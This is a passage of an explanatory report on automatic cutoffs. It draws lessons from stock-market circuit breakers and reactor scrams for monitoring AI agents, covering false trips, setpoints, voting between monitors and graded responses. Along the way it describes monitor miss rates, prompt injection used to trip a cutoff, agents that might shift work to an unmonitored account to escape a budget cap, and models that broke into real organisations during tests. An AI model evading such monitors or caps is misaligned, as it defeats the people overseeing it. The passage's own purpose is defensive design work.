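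The pause probably helped, since it interrupted a mechanical chain of sales and the price began to recover within seconds. No person could have started it in time. How much it helped is unknown, because there was no comparable market without a pause. The stop-loss orders may have been nearly used up, or buyers might have returned anyway at such low prices.

The recovery also had limits. According to FIA's *Special Report CFTC and SEC Hold First Meeting Joint Advisory Committee*, the gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal, but far fewer orders than before were waiting to trade. The pause in futures did not protect individual shares, and FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* dates a second crisis to 2:45. About 14% of securities fell further than the broad market that afternoon, some to one cent.

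The same software had paused the E-Mini several times in the autumn of 2008, in conditions that CFTC and SEC staff considered similar. Comparing how prices moved after each of those pauses would give better evidence than one afternoon in May 2010.

### Four layers, and who starts each

Brokers and exchanges now have several ways to stop trading, from a single order up to the entire market.

| Layer | What it stops | Who or what starts it |
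|---|---|---|
| Checks before each order (US) | An order that breaks a limit | The broker's software |
| Kill function (EU) | A firm's orders that have not yet traded | Usually a person at the firm |
| Price bands (US) | Trading in one share or fund | Software, with some room for the exchange to decide |
| Market-wide halt (US) | All US shares and share options | Software that follows the S&P 500 |

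**Checks before each order.** SEC Rule 15c3-5 requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to block orders that exceed set credit or capital limits, have an erroneous price or size, or appear to be duplicates. The SEC adopted the rule in 2010, so it already applied to Knight. Knight's compliance reviewers had concluded that the company met it, but they had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked. They had not considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

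In the European Union, Article 12 of Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill function", an emergency measure that lets them immediately cancel any or all of their outstanding orders at every trading venue they use. Compliance staff must have access to it or direct contact with someone who does, so it depends on a person being available. Cancelling orders doesn't reverse completed trades, and at Knight it would have achieved little unless someone also stopped the router from sending new orders.

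After the flash crash, US exchanges began pausing trading in individual shares on a trial basis. In 2012 the SEC approved a more refined system called Limit Up-Limit Down, which it describes in *New Measures to Address Market Volatility*. Software prevents trades outside a price band around a recent price, and trading pauses if the price stays at the edge of the band. According to an SEC staff memo, a share's main exchange could also declare a pause itself in certain abnormal conditions, a power the exchanges later proposed giving up.

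**Market-wide halts.** No market-wide circuit breaker tripped on 6 May 2010, according to the lessons from the official report quoted in Benzinga's *SEC Report*. The exchanges revised the thresholds in 2012. Trading now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% or 13% from the previous day's close before 3:25 p.m. A 20% fall stops trading for the rest of the day.

### Too many halts, and one that may have been missing

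On Monday 24 August 2015, prices fell sharply as soon as the US market opened. The price bands set off 1,278 trading halts, according to The TRADE's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility*. InvestmentNews' *ETF scrutiny continues after chaos of Aug. 24* reports that more than 80% of the halts were in exchange-traded products, which are mostly funds that trade like shares.

Not all of these halts were false trips, because many prices really had moved a long way. In *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, Gerig and Murphy traced the halts in funds to a surge in trading volume while fewer traders were offering to buy and sell. But a halt keeps out buyers as well as sellers, and some in the industry argued that fewer halts would have let prices recover sooner. A survey of fund providers, traders and exchange officials found that they agreed the rules should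 change but disagreed about how.

The market-wide breaker had the opposite problem that morning and failed to trigger. A large fund that tracks the S&P 500 fell by as much as 7.8%, but the official index fell only 5.2%, short of the 7% threshold. According to the SEC staff report *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015), the difference arose because the New York Stock Exchange opens trading partly by hand on volatile days, and by 9:35 it had opened only 38% of its companies in the index. The summary reprinted in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility* explains that the index still used Friday's closing prices for the others. The breaker applied its rule correctly, but to partly outdated prices. A halt might not have helped anyway, because the fund had risen back above its opening price by 9:40.

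Exchanges later extended price bands to the parts of the day that had lacked them and standardised how trading restarts after a halt, according to ThinkAdvisor's *How Exchange Rules Can Ease Turbulent Markets* (2017).

China's experience was worse. After heavy falls in 2015, the Shanghai and Shenzhen exchanges introduced a market-wide breaker in early January 2016. A move of 5% in the main index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a move of 7% ended it for the day. Within four trading days, the market had hit both thresholds twice and lost more than 10%. The authorities suspended the breaker on 8 January.

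### Does a nearby threshold speed up selling?

One explanation for what happened in China is that the circuit breaker caused some of the price falls that triggered it. Suppose an index is down 6% and trading stops at 7%. Investors who fear being unable to sell during the halt have a reason to sell now, and their sales push the index toward 7%. Researchers call this the magnet effect. Fortune's *Shut down! Why the world’s stock markets kept going quiet last week* (2020) reports this argument from critics of circuit breakers.

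MIT Sloan, the business school, describes a model that gives the effect some theoretical support. It compares the same market with and without a breaker. With the breaker, prices swing more violently as they near the threshold, and the chance of a trip rises faster and faster. The model cannot establish how strong the effect is in real markets. China's four halts also fit the model, but share prices there had been falling before the breaker existed.

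The US breaker tripped four times within eight trading days in March 2020, as the coronavirus spread. The exchanges and several trading firms reconstructed the events in the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021):

| Date | 7% threshold crossed at | S&P 500 at the end of the day |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 | Down 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 | Down 9.5% |
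| 16 March | 9:30:01 | Down 12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 | Down 5.2% |

The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy observed that prices appeared to fall faster as they approached the threshold, which either the magnet effect or a rush of bad news would produce. The center also cited the New York Stock Exchange's view that on three of the four days, the market then stayed near 7% down for most of the session.

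*Circuit Breakers and Market Quality*, a study published by the exchanges' international association, examined individual trades and quotes around the four halts. Traders tended to trade less aggressively just before a halt rather than rush to sell. After trading resumed, prices on average stabilised and trading became cheaper. A second study, *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?*, found that volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices rose immediately after reopening. It still concluded that the halts helped stabilise the market, partly because people bought more of the hardest-hit shares.

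The direct evidence on traders' behaviour in the US in 2020 goes against the magnet effect. But it covers only four halts in one crisis, during which the central bank also stepped in, and the exchanges have an interest in showing that their halts work. The spacing of the thresholds may explain why China fared differently. Chinese investors had more reason to hurry after the first halt, because a further fall of two percentage points would close the market for the day. In the US, the next threshold was six points away and brought only another 15-minute halt.

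### What carries over to AI agents

Knight's lessons apply almost directly to AI agents. Knight had checks on orders before they reached its router but too few on the orders the router sent out. For the online shop whose agents issue refunds, the equivalent output check is a limit in the payment service, which still holds if an agent misreads its instructions or repeats itself. The shop's staff also need permission to disconnect the agents before they know what is wrong. OpenAI's responders had a partial diagnosis on 27 June and let the test continue.

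A monitor for AI agents can be wrong because its readings are old, as the S&P 500 was in August 2015. If an agent's logs arrive ten minutes late, a spending total built from them will look normal for the first ten minutes after the agent starts overspending. The cutoff should treat missing or late data as a problem, not as a sign that nothing has happened.

An agent with a capped budget may show a version of the magnet effect too. If it can see how much of its budget remains, it might rush to finish before it reaches the cap, or move work to an account without one. Its owner could test for this by running the same tasks with the remaining budget visible and then hidden.

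Short pauses carry over less well to AI agents. The pause in Chicago gave buyers five seconds to come back, and they had their own reasons to do so. When an AI agent pauses, no comparable group steps in. Unless a person or another program corrects something during the pause, the agent will probably resume the same mistake, as Knight's router would have after five seconds.

An exchange also controls the only place where its contract trades, while an AI agent may work through e-mail, a payment service and several cloud accounts. Stock markets have trouble when trading can move elsewhere. On 6 May 2010 the New York Stock Exchange automatically slowed trading in some shares, and CFTC and SEC staff examined claims that this sent orders to other venues and made prices fall further, though others believed the slowdown had helped. US market-wide halts avoid this problem by covering every stock exchange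 at once, but no common rule covers all the services an AI agent can reach.

A trading halt is easy to reverse. The shares still exist, the exchange holds an auction to restart trading, and it can cancel some of the worst trades, as exchanges did after the flash crash. But an agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave some records in the old system and some in the new one, and restarting it could copy records twice. A rate of false trips that a stock exchange can tolerate may therefore be far too high for such an agent.

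## Deciding when an automatic cutoff is worth its false trips

An automatic cutoff prevents harm only on the rare occasions when something is really wrong, but its false trips cost money all year. An owner deciding whether to install one therefore needs a rough estimate of what each false trip costs.

### What a false trip costs a reactor

A reactor that trips stops producing electricity to sell. NukeWorker's *Operating Reactor Scrams*, an unofficial tally, lists 779 scrams at US reactors since 2011. Over the last five years, reactors took about 11 days on average to return to full power after a scram. The Callaway plant in Missouri can supply 1,194 megawatts, so 11 days without output would cost it about $12.6 million in sales (315,000 megawatt-hours at an assumed $40 per megawatt-hour). A false trip probably costs less, because the average includes scrams after which something needed repair,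 and because a plant sells some electricity while its reactor returns to full power.

Trips also cause wear. The sudden change in temperature stresses metal parts, and every trip uses the shutdown equipment itself. NRC staff thought frequent use had probably worn out the parts that stuck at Salem.

A false trip can temporarily make a plant less safe. Nuclear fuel keeps giving off heat after the chain reaction stops, so each scram puts a new demand on the cooling systems, and an accident could follow if they failed. The NRC therefore treats scrams as "initiating events". It also has a separate indicator for scrams with complications. In *Reactor Oversight Process Whitepaper*, Riti (2026), writing for the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade group, argues that the NRC should drop this indicator because every unplanned scram already leads to a follow-up inspection and counts toward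 the main indicator.

The NRC defines that main indicator as the number of unplanned scrams per 7,000 critical hours. A reactor is critical when its chain reaction sustains itself, and 7,000 hours is about 80% of a year. The website AI Analytics puts the limit for the best rating at three scrams. It says the indicator covers only automatic scrams, but Riti states that manual ones count too. According to GlobalSpec, the NRC moved Callaway out of the top performance category after it had three unplanned scrams in the last nine months of 2020 and ran for fewer hours than normal. Most plants do far better. NukeWorker's total works out at about 50 scrams a year, or roughly one per reactor every two years.

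The number of scrams has probably been falling. Idaho National Laboratory's *Initiating Event Rates* (2023) found that general transients, the ordinary disturbances that trip a reactor, became less frequent at pressurised water reactors between 2013 and 2022. If the true rate had stayed the same, a trend that clear would turn up by chance about 1% of the time. Starting in 2013 may exaggerate the fall, though, because NukeWorker counted 69 scrams that year, the highest in its tally.

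Operators started 315 of the 779 scrams, so people trip reactors often. None of these counts separates false trips from genuine ones.

### What a false trip costs an AI service

For an AI system, the harm from a false trip depends mostly on how much the cutoff stops. A false block in Claude Code usually leads only to a retry. Anthropic notes that if every false block ended the session instead, even a 0.4% rate would be a serious problem for long tasks. Ending a session can discard hours of work or leave a database migration half finished.

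Stopping a whole model also disrupts the services that depend on it. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told McEachran that a shutdown triggered too aggressively could cause economic harm. The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026) raises a similar concern about power grids and financial systems, because they are highly interconnected.

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic had no way to check its users' nationality at that scale, so it disabled the models for everyone, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* adds that users in the UK lost access without warning. The order was deliberate, but a false trip of the same breadth would have cut off the same people.

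In November 2026, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published *AI Kill Switches*, an analysis of this problem for policymakers. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) explain that a shutdown can disconnect one chip or an entire data centre, and can block one network address or many. A broader shutdown may cause more collateral disruption. They suggest looking for the least disruptive action, or combination of actions, that will halt the incident, but accept that an agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may justify a broader shutdown. The analysis does not quantify the disruption, so an owner has to estimate it for each kind of stop.

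Attackers might also trigger a cutoff to cause an outage. Claude Code's auto mode ends an unattended run after blocking three commands in a row, so an attacker could end the run by planting instructions in a web page that lead the agent to attempt three forbidden commands in a row. In a test commissioned by Anthropic, none of 720 attempts to hijack its newest models through planted instructions succeeded under auto mode. But the test counted an attempt as a success only if it led to a harmful action, so the result does not show how often such attacks would stop the agent.

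### Comparing the yearly costs

Suppose a system has f dangerous events a year, and each one that a shutdown misses causes a loss L. People miss a share p_h of these events and cause s_h false trips a year. An automatic cutoff misses a share p_a and causes s_a false trips. If each false trip costs C, the yearly costs are

people: f × p_h × L + s_h × C

automatic: f × p_a × L + s_a × C

The automatic cutoff is cheaper if the losses it prevents exceed the cost of its additional false trips:

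f(p_h − p_a)L > (s_a − s_h)C

The figures in this example are illustrative. A dangerous event happens once every two years (f = 0.5) and costs $20 million if nothing stops it. The automatic cutoff misses 5% of events and causes 100 false trips a year, which cost $50,000 each. People cause no false trips.

| | Ten seconds available | One hour available |
|---|---|---|
| Events people miss | 90% | 6% |
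| Events the cutoff misses | 5% | 5% |
| Losses the cutoff prevents, per year | $8.5 million | $0.1 million |
| Cost of its false trips, per year | $5 million | $5 million |
| Cheaper choice | Automatic | People |
| Break-even number of false trips per year | 170 | 2 |

The cutoff and its false trips are the same in both cases, but the cutoff is worth the money only when people have less time and are therefore more likely to act too late. At 100 false trips a year, automatic and human-initiated shutdown cost the same if people miss 55% of events. A crew as fast as the Oak Ridge crews with the condenser leak would miss that share if it had little more than a minute to act.

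The example favors human-initiated shutdown by assuming that people never cause a false trip. People who follow OpenAI's rule of pausing when in doubt will sometimes pause unnecessarily. If they caused 40 false trips a year, the cutoff would add only 60, and its extra cost would fall to $3 million.

The rule also treats people and the cutoff as alternatives, whereas a reactor has both. Suppose the people stay on duty behind the cutoff and their misses are independent of its misses. With an hour available, only 0.06 × 0.05 = 0.3% of events would get past both. Adding the cutoff would then prevent $570,000 in losses a year, and the break-even number would rise from 2 false trips to 11. If both rely on the same monitor, the number lies between 2 and 11, because when the monitor misses an event, the people get no alarm either. People alone would still be the cheaper choice in this example.

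### Why most alarms are false

A monitor can classify almost every command correctly and still raise mostly false alarms, because harmless commands vastly outnumber dangerous ones.

Claude Code's check blocks 0.4% of harmless commands and misses 17% of dangerous ones, according to figures Anthropic published in 2026. The share of commands that are dangerous is not public. If it were 1 in 10,000, a million inspected commands would include 100 dangerous ones, and the check would block 83 of them. It would also block about 4,000 of the 999,900 harmless commands, so only about 2% of the blocked commands would be dangerous.

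The result depends heavily on the assumed share:

| Share of commands that are dangerous | Dangerous commands blocked, per million inspected | Harmless commands blocked, per million inspected | Blocks that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8,300 | 3,960 | 68% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 830 | 3,996 | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 83 | 4,000 | 2% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 8 | 4,000 | 0.2% |

Catching more of the dangerous commands would hardly raise the share of blocks that are correct. If 1 in 10,000 commands is dangerous, a check that caught all of them would still be correct in only 2.4% of its blocks. For half its blocks to be correct with the same share of dangerous commands, the present check would have to block harmless commands about 48 times less often.

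This is why the miss rate matters less here than the false-block rate, even though published miss rates vary widely. Anthropic strengthened the check after Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked it with synthetic examples, and reports a miss rate of 7% for the strengthened version. The false-block rate of 0.4% comes from commands by Anthropic employees and may not hold elsewhere. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that on tasks with deliberately ambiguous instructions, the check missed 81% of dangerous actions overall and blocked 31.9% of the harmless actions it inspected.

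You can't tell much about how useful a monitor is from the number of blocks alone. At Gusto, a payroll software company, about 10% of sessions include a block, which Anthropic presents as evidence that auto mode is useful. But if each session contained 26 inspected commands, all harmless, a monitor that wrongly blocked 0.4% of them would still produce at least one block in about 10% of sessions. Gusto would have to check a sample of the blocked commands to find out how many were dangerous.

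Anthropic examined a sample of sessions that its safety system had flagged for review. An AI model graded them and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 2.4% of the auto mode sessions and 6.3% of those with manual approval. The other flags were not necessarily false, since some of those sessions may have involved milder harm or harm that the user requested. Still, someone responding to these flags would rarely have found serious harm of this kind.

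If people had to verify every alarm, the false ones would take up most of their time. At half an hour each, the limit OpenAI sets for checking a severe alert, 4,083 alarms would take about 2,000 hours, roughly a year's work for one person. Only about one in every 49 alarms would turn out to be a dangerous command, so reviewers could easily start assuming that the next alarm is false.

False alarms don't make an automatic cutoff less responsive, and it can be worthwhile even if nearly all its trips are false. In the example with ten seconds available, the cutoff stops about one real event every two years and trips falsely 100 times a year. Fewer than 1 in 200 of its trips are genuine, but it still saves $3.5 million a year, net of the cost of the false trips.

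However, the number of false trips grows with the number of commands. If every block shut down a whole service, a false-block rate of 0.4% would produce the example's 100 false trips after only 25,000 harmless commands. Twenty agents that each ran 100 inspected commands a day would reach that number in less than two weeks. At $50,000 a trip, the false trips would cost $5 million, more than most owners could afford every two weeks. This error rate may be acceptable for a minor response, such as refusing one command, but a more disruptive response needs a much more selective trigger.

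### Where the rule can mislead

The frequency of dangerous events, f, is usually the hardest number to find. The NRC counts accident precursors, which are events that could have led to a serious accident if more had gone wrong, and tracks their frequency over a decade. Anthropic keeps an internal log of its agents' misbehaviour, but f can't be calculated from a list of incidents alone.

An owner can get around part of this problem by calculating how large f would have to be for the cutoff to be worth its false trips. With ten seconds available, the cutoff in the example is worth them if a dangerous event happens more than about 0.29 times a year, or once every 3.4 years. With an hour available, there would have to be more than 25 events a year. An owner would probably notice that many, so leaving the one-hour case to people is fairly safe even with a poor estimate of f.

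The ten-second case is harder because a period without events is weak evidence that events are rare. An event that happens once every 3.4 years on average has about a 75% chance of not happening in any given year. The owner would need about ten years without an event to conclude with 95% confidence that such events are rarer than that. An AI company may replace its models several times a year, so it will never have ten years of comparable data.

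Average cost is not enough to choose a design when losses are very large. With an hour available, the automatic cutoff would become cheaper on average if a missed event cost more than $1 billion, but that result depends entirely on people missing 6% of events and the cutoff missing 5%. The owner would need roughly 8,000 trials of each to tell those rates apart reliably. The cheaper choice would also not be safe enough, because a cutoff that misses 5% of events would let a disaster through once every 40 years on average, and a company destroyed by the first disaster could not spread its losses over 40 years. For a loss that nobody can recover from, the owner should first set the highest acceptable chance of it. The owner should then add independent protections or remove the agent's dangerous permissions until the system meets that limit, and choose between the remaining designs on cost.

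The rule also gives a different answer if the owner leaves out losses that fall on other people. In July 2026, Hugging Face suffered the break-in, but OpenAI would have borne the cost of stopping the test. In the ten-second example, a company that bears less than 59% of the loss would save money by going without the cutoff, even though total losses would be higher. Similarly, a developer that counts only its own lost sales from a false trip will leave out the harm to hospitals or shops that use its model. Both L and C should therefore include harm to outsiders.

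Finally, the rule counts false trips and missed events separately, but people who are tired of false trips may switch the system off. Users of Claude Code do something similar with its permission prompts. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions start with the permission checks bypassed, and that 62% of users have at some point bypassed them or told the program not to ask again about shell commands. Gusto adopted auto mode partly because constant prompts were pushing its engineers to bypass the checks. Prompts interrupt people far more often than shutdowns would, so these shares may overstate how often people would disable a cutoff.

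Suppose, though, that staff disabled the cutoff in the ten-second example for a quarter of the time. While it was off, people would have to stop the dangerous events themselves and would miss 90% of them. Over the whole year, the share of missed events would be

0.75 × 5% + 0.25 × 90% ≈ 26%

That is five times the 5% the owner had planned for. Making the cutoff more sensitive could then increase missed events, if the extra false trips lead staff to leave it off more often. When estimating p_a, the owner should count the hours when the cutoff is off as well as the events it misses while on.

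## Setting thresholds, voting and graded responses

Raising a cutoff's threshold reduces its false trips, but the cutoff then acts later, leaving less time to prevent the harm. How high the threshold can go depends on how quickly the shutdown works.

### How high the trip point can go

US regulations require a reactor's owner to choose certain setpoints, the readings at which the system trips, so that the automatic action corrects the problem before the reading passes a safety limit. A diagram in a draft guide, the NRC's *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (1996), shows several values between normal operation and that limit. For a reading that is dangerous when high, such as pressure, they rise in this order:

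1. normal operation
2. the setpoint
3. the allowable value, which is the furthest the setpoint may have drifted when technicians test it
4. the analytical limit, the reading at which the safety analysis assumes the trip starts
5. the safety limit

The gap between the analytical limit and the safety limit allows for delay, because the pressure keeps rising until the trip takes effect. The gap between the setpoint and the analytical limit allows for instrument error. The remaining gap, between normal operation and the setpoint, protects against false trips.

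Under the NRC's current guide, *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2021), owners estimate each random error so that their figure covers 95% of cases with 95% confidence. The guide also describes a debate about how to combine drift over several periods. Suppose a gauge may drift by 0.25% of its range every six months and technicians adjust it every 24 months. If it always drifts the same way, the drift over the four periods adds up to 1%. If each period's drift is random, engineers can combine them as √(4 × 0.25²) = 0.5%. Allowing for 1% instead of 0.5% moves the setpoint closer to normal operation and causes more false trips.

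The NRC found that some early plants had setpoints exactly at the permitted limit, with no margin for drift. Other setpoints were so close to the end of the instrument's range that drift carried them past it, and the trip could no longer work.

The online shop whose agents issue refunds can calculate its setpoint in the same way:

setpoint = limit − (payout rate × delay) − counting error

Suppose the shop wants to pay out no more than $20,000 in any hour and has capped each refund at $20, so its twenty agents can pay out at most $4,000 a minute. Payment records reach the monitor within 25 seconds and a stop takes up to 35 seconds more, so up to $4,000 more can be paid out before the agents stop. The monitor's total may also be off by $1,000. The highest safe setpoint is then $20,000 − $4,000 − $1,000 = $15,000. If genuine refunds reach $9,000 in the busiest hour, the shop has a margin of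 $6,000 against false trips.

Cutting the delay from one minute to 15 seconds would raise the setpoint to $18,000 and the margin to $9,000. A faster shutdown therefore allows fewer false trips for the same protection. Without the $20 cap, the agents could pay out $40,000 during the one-minute delay, and no setpoint would keep the total below $20,000.

### How many sensors must agree

Designers can also install several sensors and choose a voting rule. Under "one out of two", either of two sensors can trip the system. Under "two out of three", any two of three sensors must agree to trip it.

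Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, derive approximations for the chance that the sensors fail when a real emergency occurs. Let λ be the rate of dangerous failures that stay hidden until the next test, and T the time between tests. The chance that one sensor has failed grows from zero just after a test to about λT just before the next, so it averages λT/2. The other rules follow from this:

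- One out of two fails only if both sensors have failed. The average of (λt)² over the interval is (λT)²/3.
- Two out of two fails if either sensor has failed, which doubles λT/2 to λT.
- Two out of three fails if any two sensors have failed. There are three such pairs, so the chance is 3 × (λT)²/3 = (λT)².

The process industry standard IEC 61511 requires designers to specify the highest acceptable rate of false trips but gives no formula for calculating the rate. *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) provides formulas based on how often a sensor wrongly signals danger (the safe failure rate, λs) and how long it takes to repair (R). When two sensors must agree to trigger a shutdown, a false trip occurs only if a second one fails before technicians have repaired the first.

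With λ = 0.01 a year, T = 1 year, λs = 0.05 a year and R = 24 hours (0.00274 years), the results are:

| Voting rule | Chance of failure on demand | False trips per year | One false trip every |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | λT/2 = 0.005 | λs = 0.05 | 20 years |
| One out of two | (λT)²/3 = 0.00003 | 2λs = 0.1 | 10 years |
| Two out of two | λT = 0.01 | 2λs²R = 0.000014 | 73,000 years |
| Two out of three | (λT)² = 0.0001 | 6λs²R = 0.00004 | 24,000 years |

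One-out-of-two voting gives the best protection but causes twice as many false trips as a single sensor. Two-out-of-two voting nearly eliminates false trips but doubles the chance of a missed trip. Two-out-of-three voting has fewer false trips and fewer missed trips than a single sensor.

These figures assume that the sensors fail independently. In practice, some failures have a common cause, such as a bad batch of parts or a technician who miscalibrates all three sensors. Lundteigen and Rausand treat the common-cause share, β, as one extra component whose failure disables the whole group. If β is 5%, it adds

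βλT/2 = 0.05 × 0.01 / 2 = 0.00025

This is two and a half times the ideal figure for two out of three. The remaining 95% of failures contribute about 0.00009, so the total is 0.00034.

| Voting rule | Ideal chance of failure | With 5% common cause | One false trip every, with 5% common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| One out of two | 0.00003 | 0.00028 | 10 years |
| Two out of three | 0.0001 | 0.00034 | 390 years |

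The last column assumes the same 5% share for false signals, although Ye notes that this share may differ. Two-out-of-three voting is now almost as safe as one-out-of-two and causes about one-fortieth as many false trips.

Adding more identical sensors hardly helps. With three sensors, any one of which can trip the system, the ideal chance of failure drops to 0.00000025, but common causes keep the total at about 0.00025. Testing twice a year would halve that total. Common causes can also account for much more than 5% of failures. NRC analysts put the chance that Salem's second breaker would fail with the first at 19%. At that share, the two-out-of-three total would be about 0.001, ten times the ideal.

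Voting also doesn't prevent false trips caused by harmless events that resemble danger. *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, by Lundteigen and Rausand, gives the examples of a reflection of the sun that a fire detector mistakes for a flame, and a real flame from welding. Three flame detectors pointed at the same welder may all respond correctly and still cause a false trip. Most false alarms from AI monitors are probably of this kind, since a legitimate command can look just like a dangerous one.

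### When AI monitors fail together

AI monitors that read the same log all fail at once if it stops recording. Monitors with separate logs can still make the same mistakes if they share a model or a developer. The startup Capsule Security, for example, sells an "AI circuit breaker" that judges an agent's actions before they run. According to SiliconANGLE's *Capsule Security fine-tunes Nvidia Nemotron models to stop rogue AI agents* (2026), the product is built on two models from the same Nvidia family.

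Researchers have measured shared errors among AI models that answer questions or grade answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models on one leaderboard both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, so replacing both monitors with better ones could make their errors less independent.

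A panel's size can therefore be misleading. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of AI-generated product labels, estimates how many independent votes n judges are worth as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Its 21 judges had a correlation of 0.36, which made them worth about 2.6 independent votes. Even a thousand such judges would be worth fewer than three. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges were worth about 2.2 votes, and all nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent judges would have been expected to share an error on fewer than one. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a somewhat better result, 3.5 votes from ten judges, but changing the model family or the prompt did not remove the shared errors.

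The correlations in *SynthAVE* were 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. To see what they could mean for a cutoff, take two monitors that each miss 17% of dangerous commands and block 0.4% of harmless ones, as Claude Code's check does. If each has error rate p, both are wrong together with probability p² + ρp(1 − p):

| | Independent | Different families | Same family |
|---|---|---|---|
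| Dangerous commands missed if either monitor can block | 2.9% | 7.7% | 10.4% |
| Harmless commands blocked if both must agree | 0.0016% | 0.14% | 0.21% |

A second monitor from the same family still helps, but far less than multiplying the error rates would imply. The correlations come from product labels, so they may be higher or lower for commands.

Monitors that measure different things are less likely to share blind spots:

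| Signal | What could set it off | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Network traffic | An unusually large transfer of data | A deletion in a database the agent normally uses |
| Spending | Refunds far above the usual hourly total | A leaked file |
| Permissions used | Repeated refusals, or a token the agent has never used before | Harm within the agent's usual permissions |

The owner can measure how different two monitors are by staging incidents. Suppose each monitor misses 20 out of 100. If their errors are independent, they should have about four misses in common. If they both miss the same 15, adding the second monitor has reduced the missed incidents only from 20 to 15, and the owner should look for another signal.

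Two-out-of-three voting is poorly suited to monitors that watch different signals. A leaked file might show up only in the network traffic, so the other two monitors would outvote the one that detected it. It is better to let any single monitor start a mild response immediately and require agreement only for a severe one.

### Matching the response to the evidence

The responses below run from cheap and easily reversible to costly:

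| Response | Cost of a false alarm | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Slow the agent down | Work takes longer | One harmful command can still get through |
| Block one command or tool | The agent has to find another way | The other way may also be harmful |
| Pause one agent | Its task waits | Jobs it has already started may continue |
| Revoke its access | Someone has to restore access and check unfinished work | Other credentials may still work |
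| Stop all agents of a type | Everyone who relies on them has to wait | A false alarm disrupts many people at once |

At the online shop, the payment service could start slowing refunds when the hourly total reaches $10,000, before it hits the $15,000 setpoint. If the service limits the agents to a combined $400 a minute instead of $4,000, the total takes 12.5 minutes to rise from $10,000 to $15,000 instead of 75 seconds. Genuine refunds average $150 a minute even in the busiest hour, so customers would hardly notice a false alarm. However, *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that rate limits cannot prevent a single high-impact action.

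*RATION* (2026), a research system, checks commands before they run. It blocks any command that breaks an explicit rule. If a command would exceed a soft limit on the agent's behaviour, the system holds it and asks the agent to reconsider. After each hold, the soft limit rises to 1.5 times its previous value, to avoid constant interruptions. If an agent kept exceeding the soft limit, it would be more than eleven times its original value after six holds, so the designer also needs a fixed hard limit.

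A system can also leave the agent running with fewer permissions, a response that *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) calls "narrow". Companies using AWS Bedrock, Amazon's platform for building AI applications, can give each agent its own identity, as a DigiCert executive advised in IT Brew. Revoking one agent's access then leaves the others working.

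Nvidia enforces its limits on separate hardware. Its Sentry software runs on a processor on the agent's only path to its AI model, and monitors network traffic and the memory in which the agent runs. NVIDIA (2026) claims that Sentry can contain an agent within milliseconds, but recognising the misbehaviour may take much longer. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA überwacht NVIDIA* ("NVIDIA monitors NVIDIA") considers it an open question whether Sentry can recognise misbehaviour reliably. According to Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026), Sentry also requires supported hardware, which means many owners could not simply add it to their existing servers.

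The right response also depends on why the agent is misbehaving. According to the Finnish technology site ETN, the security company Check Point recommends stopping an agent immediately if an attacker has hijacked it. Check Point considers overeager agents a more common problem and prefers to block their dangerous actions and suggest safe alternatives. The company, which sells security products, tested this approach in a research setting. It prevented attacks about as well as blocking alone, and agents finished almost as many tasks as they did without any protection. If a monitor can't tell in time whether an agent is hijacked or overeager, pausing it is the safer choice.

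### Pausing first, then asking a person

An automatic pause stops the agent at machine speed and gives a person time to find out whether the alarm was real. In the earlier example with ten seconds available, the automatic cutoff was cheaper than relying on people, but its 100 false trips a year cost $50,000 each.

Suppose the same monitor pauses the agent instead of shutting the service down, and each false pause costs $2,000, including the reviewer's time. Suppose also that reviewers wrongly let the agent continue in 10% of the real events the monitor catches.

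| | Losses from dangerous events, per year | Cost of false trips, per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | $9 million | $0 | $9 million |
| Automatic shutdown | $0.5 million | $5 million | $5.5 million |
| Automatic pause with human review | $1.45 million | $0.2 million | $1.65 million |

The pause still has the lowest expected loss unless reviewers wrongly release about half of the real events. That could happen if frequent false alarms lead them to expect another one.

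Some situations should lead to a review even if the agent has not broken a rule. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) proposes a review whenever an agent fails repeatedly, discovers real infrastructure or cannot tell whether its target is simulated. This requirement might have stopped Anthropic's models before they broke into real organisations during security tests.

A review can prevent harm only if the pause comes first, so the system has to hold a deletion or payment command until the reviewer decides. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) describes a gateway that holds such commands and shows the reviewer the exact command, the agent's reason for it and a preview of its effects. The approval applies only to that command and expires, so the agent cannot reuse it. The gateway refuses deletions in live systems outright, and a reviewer cannot approve them.

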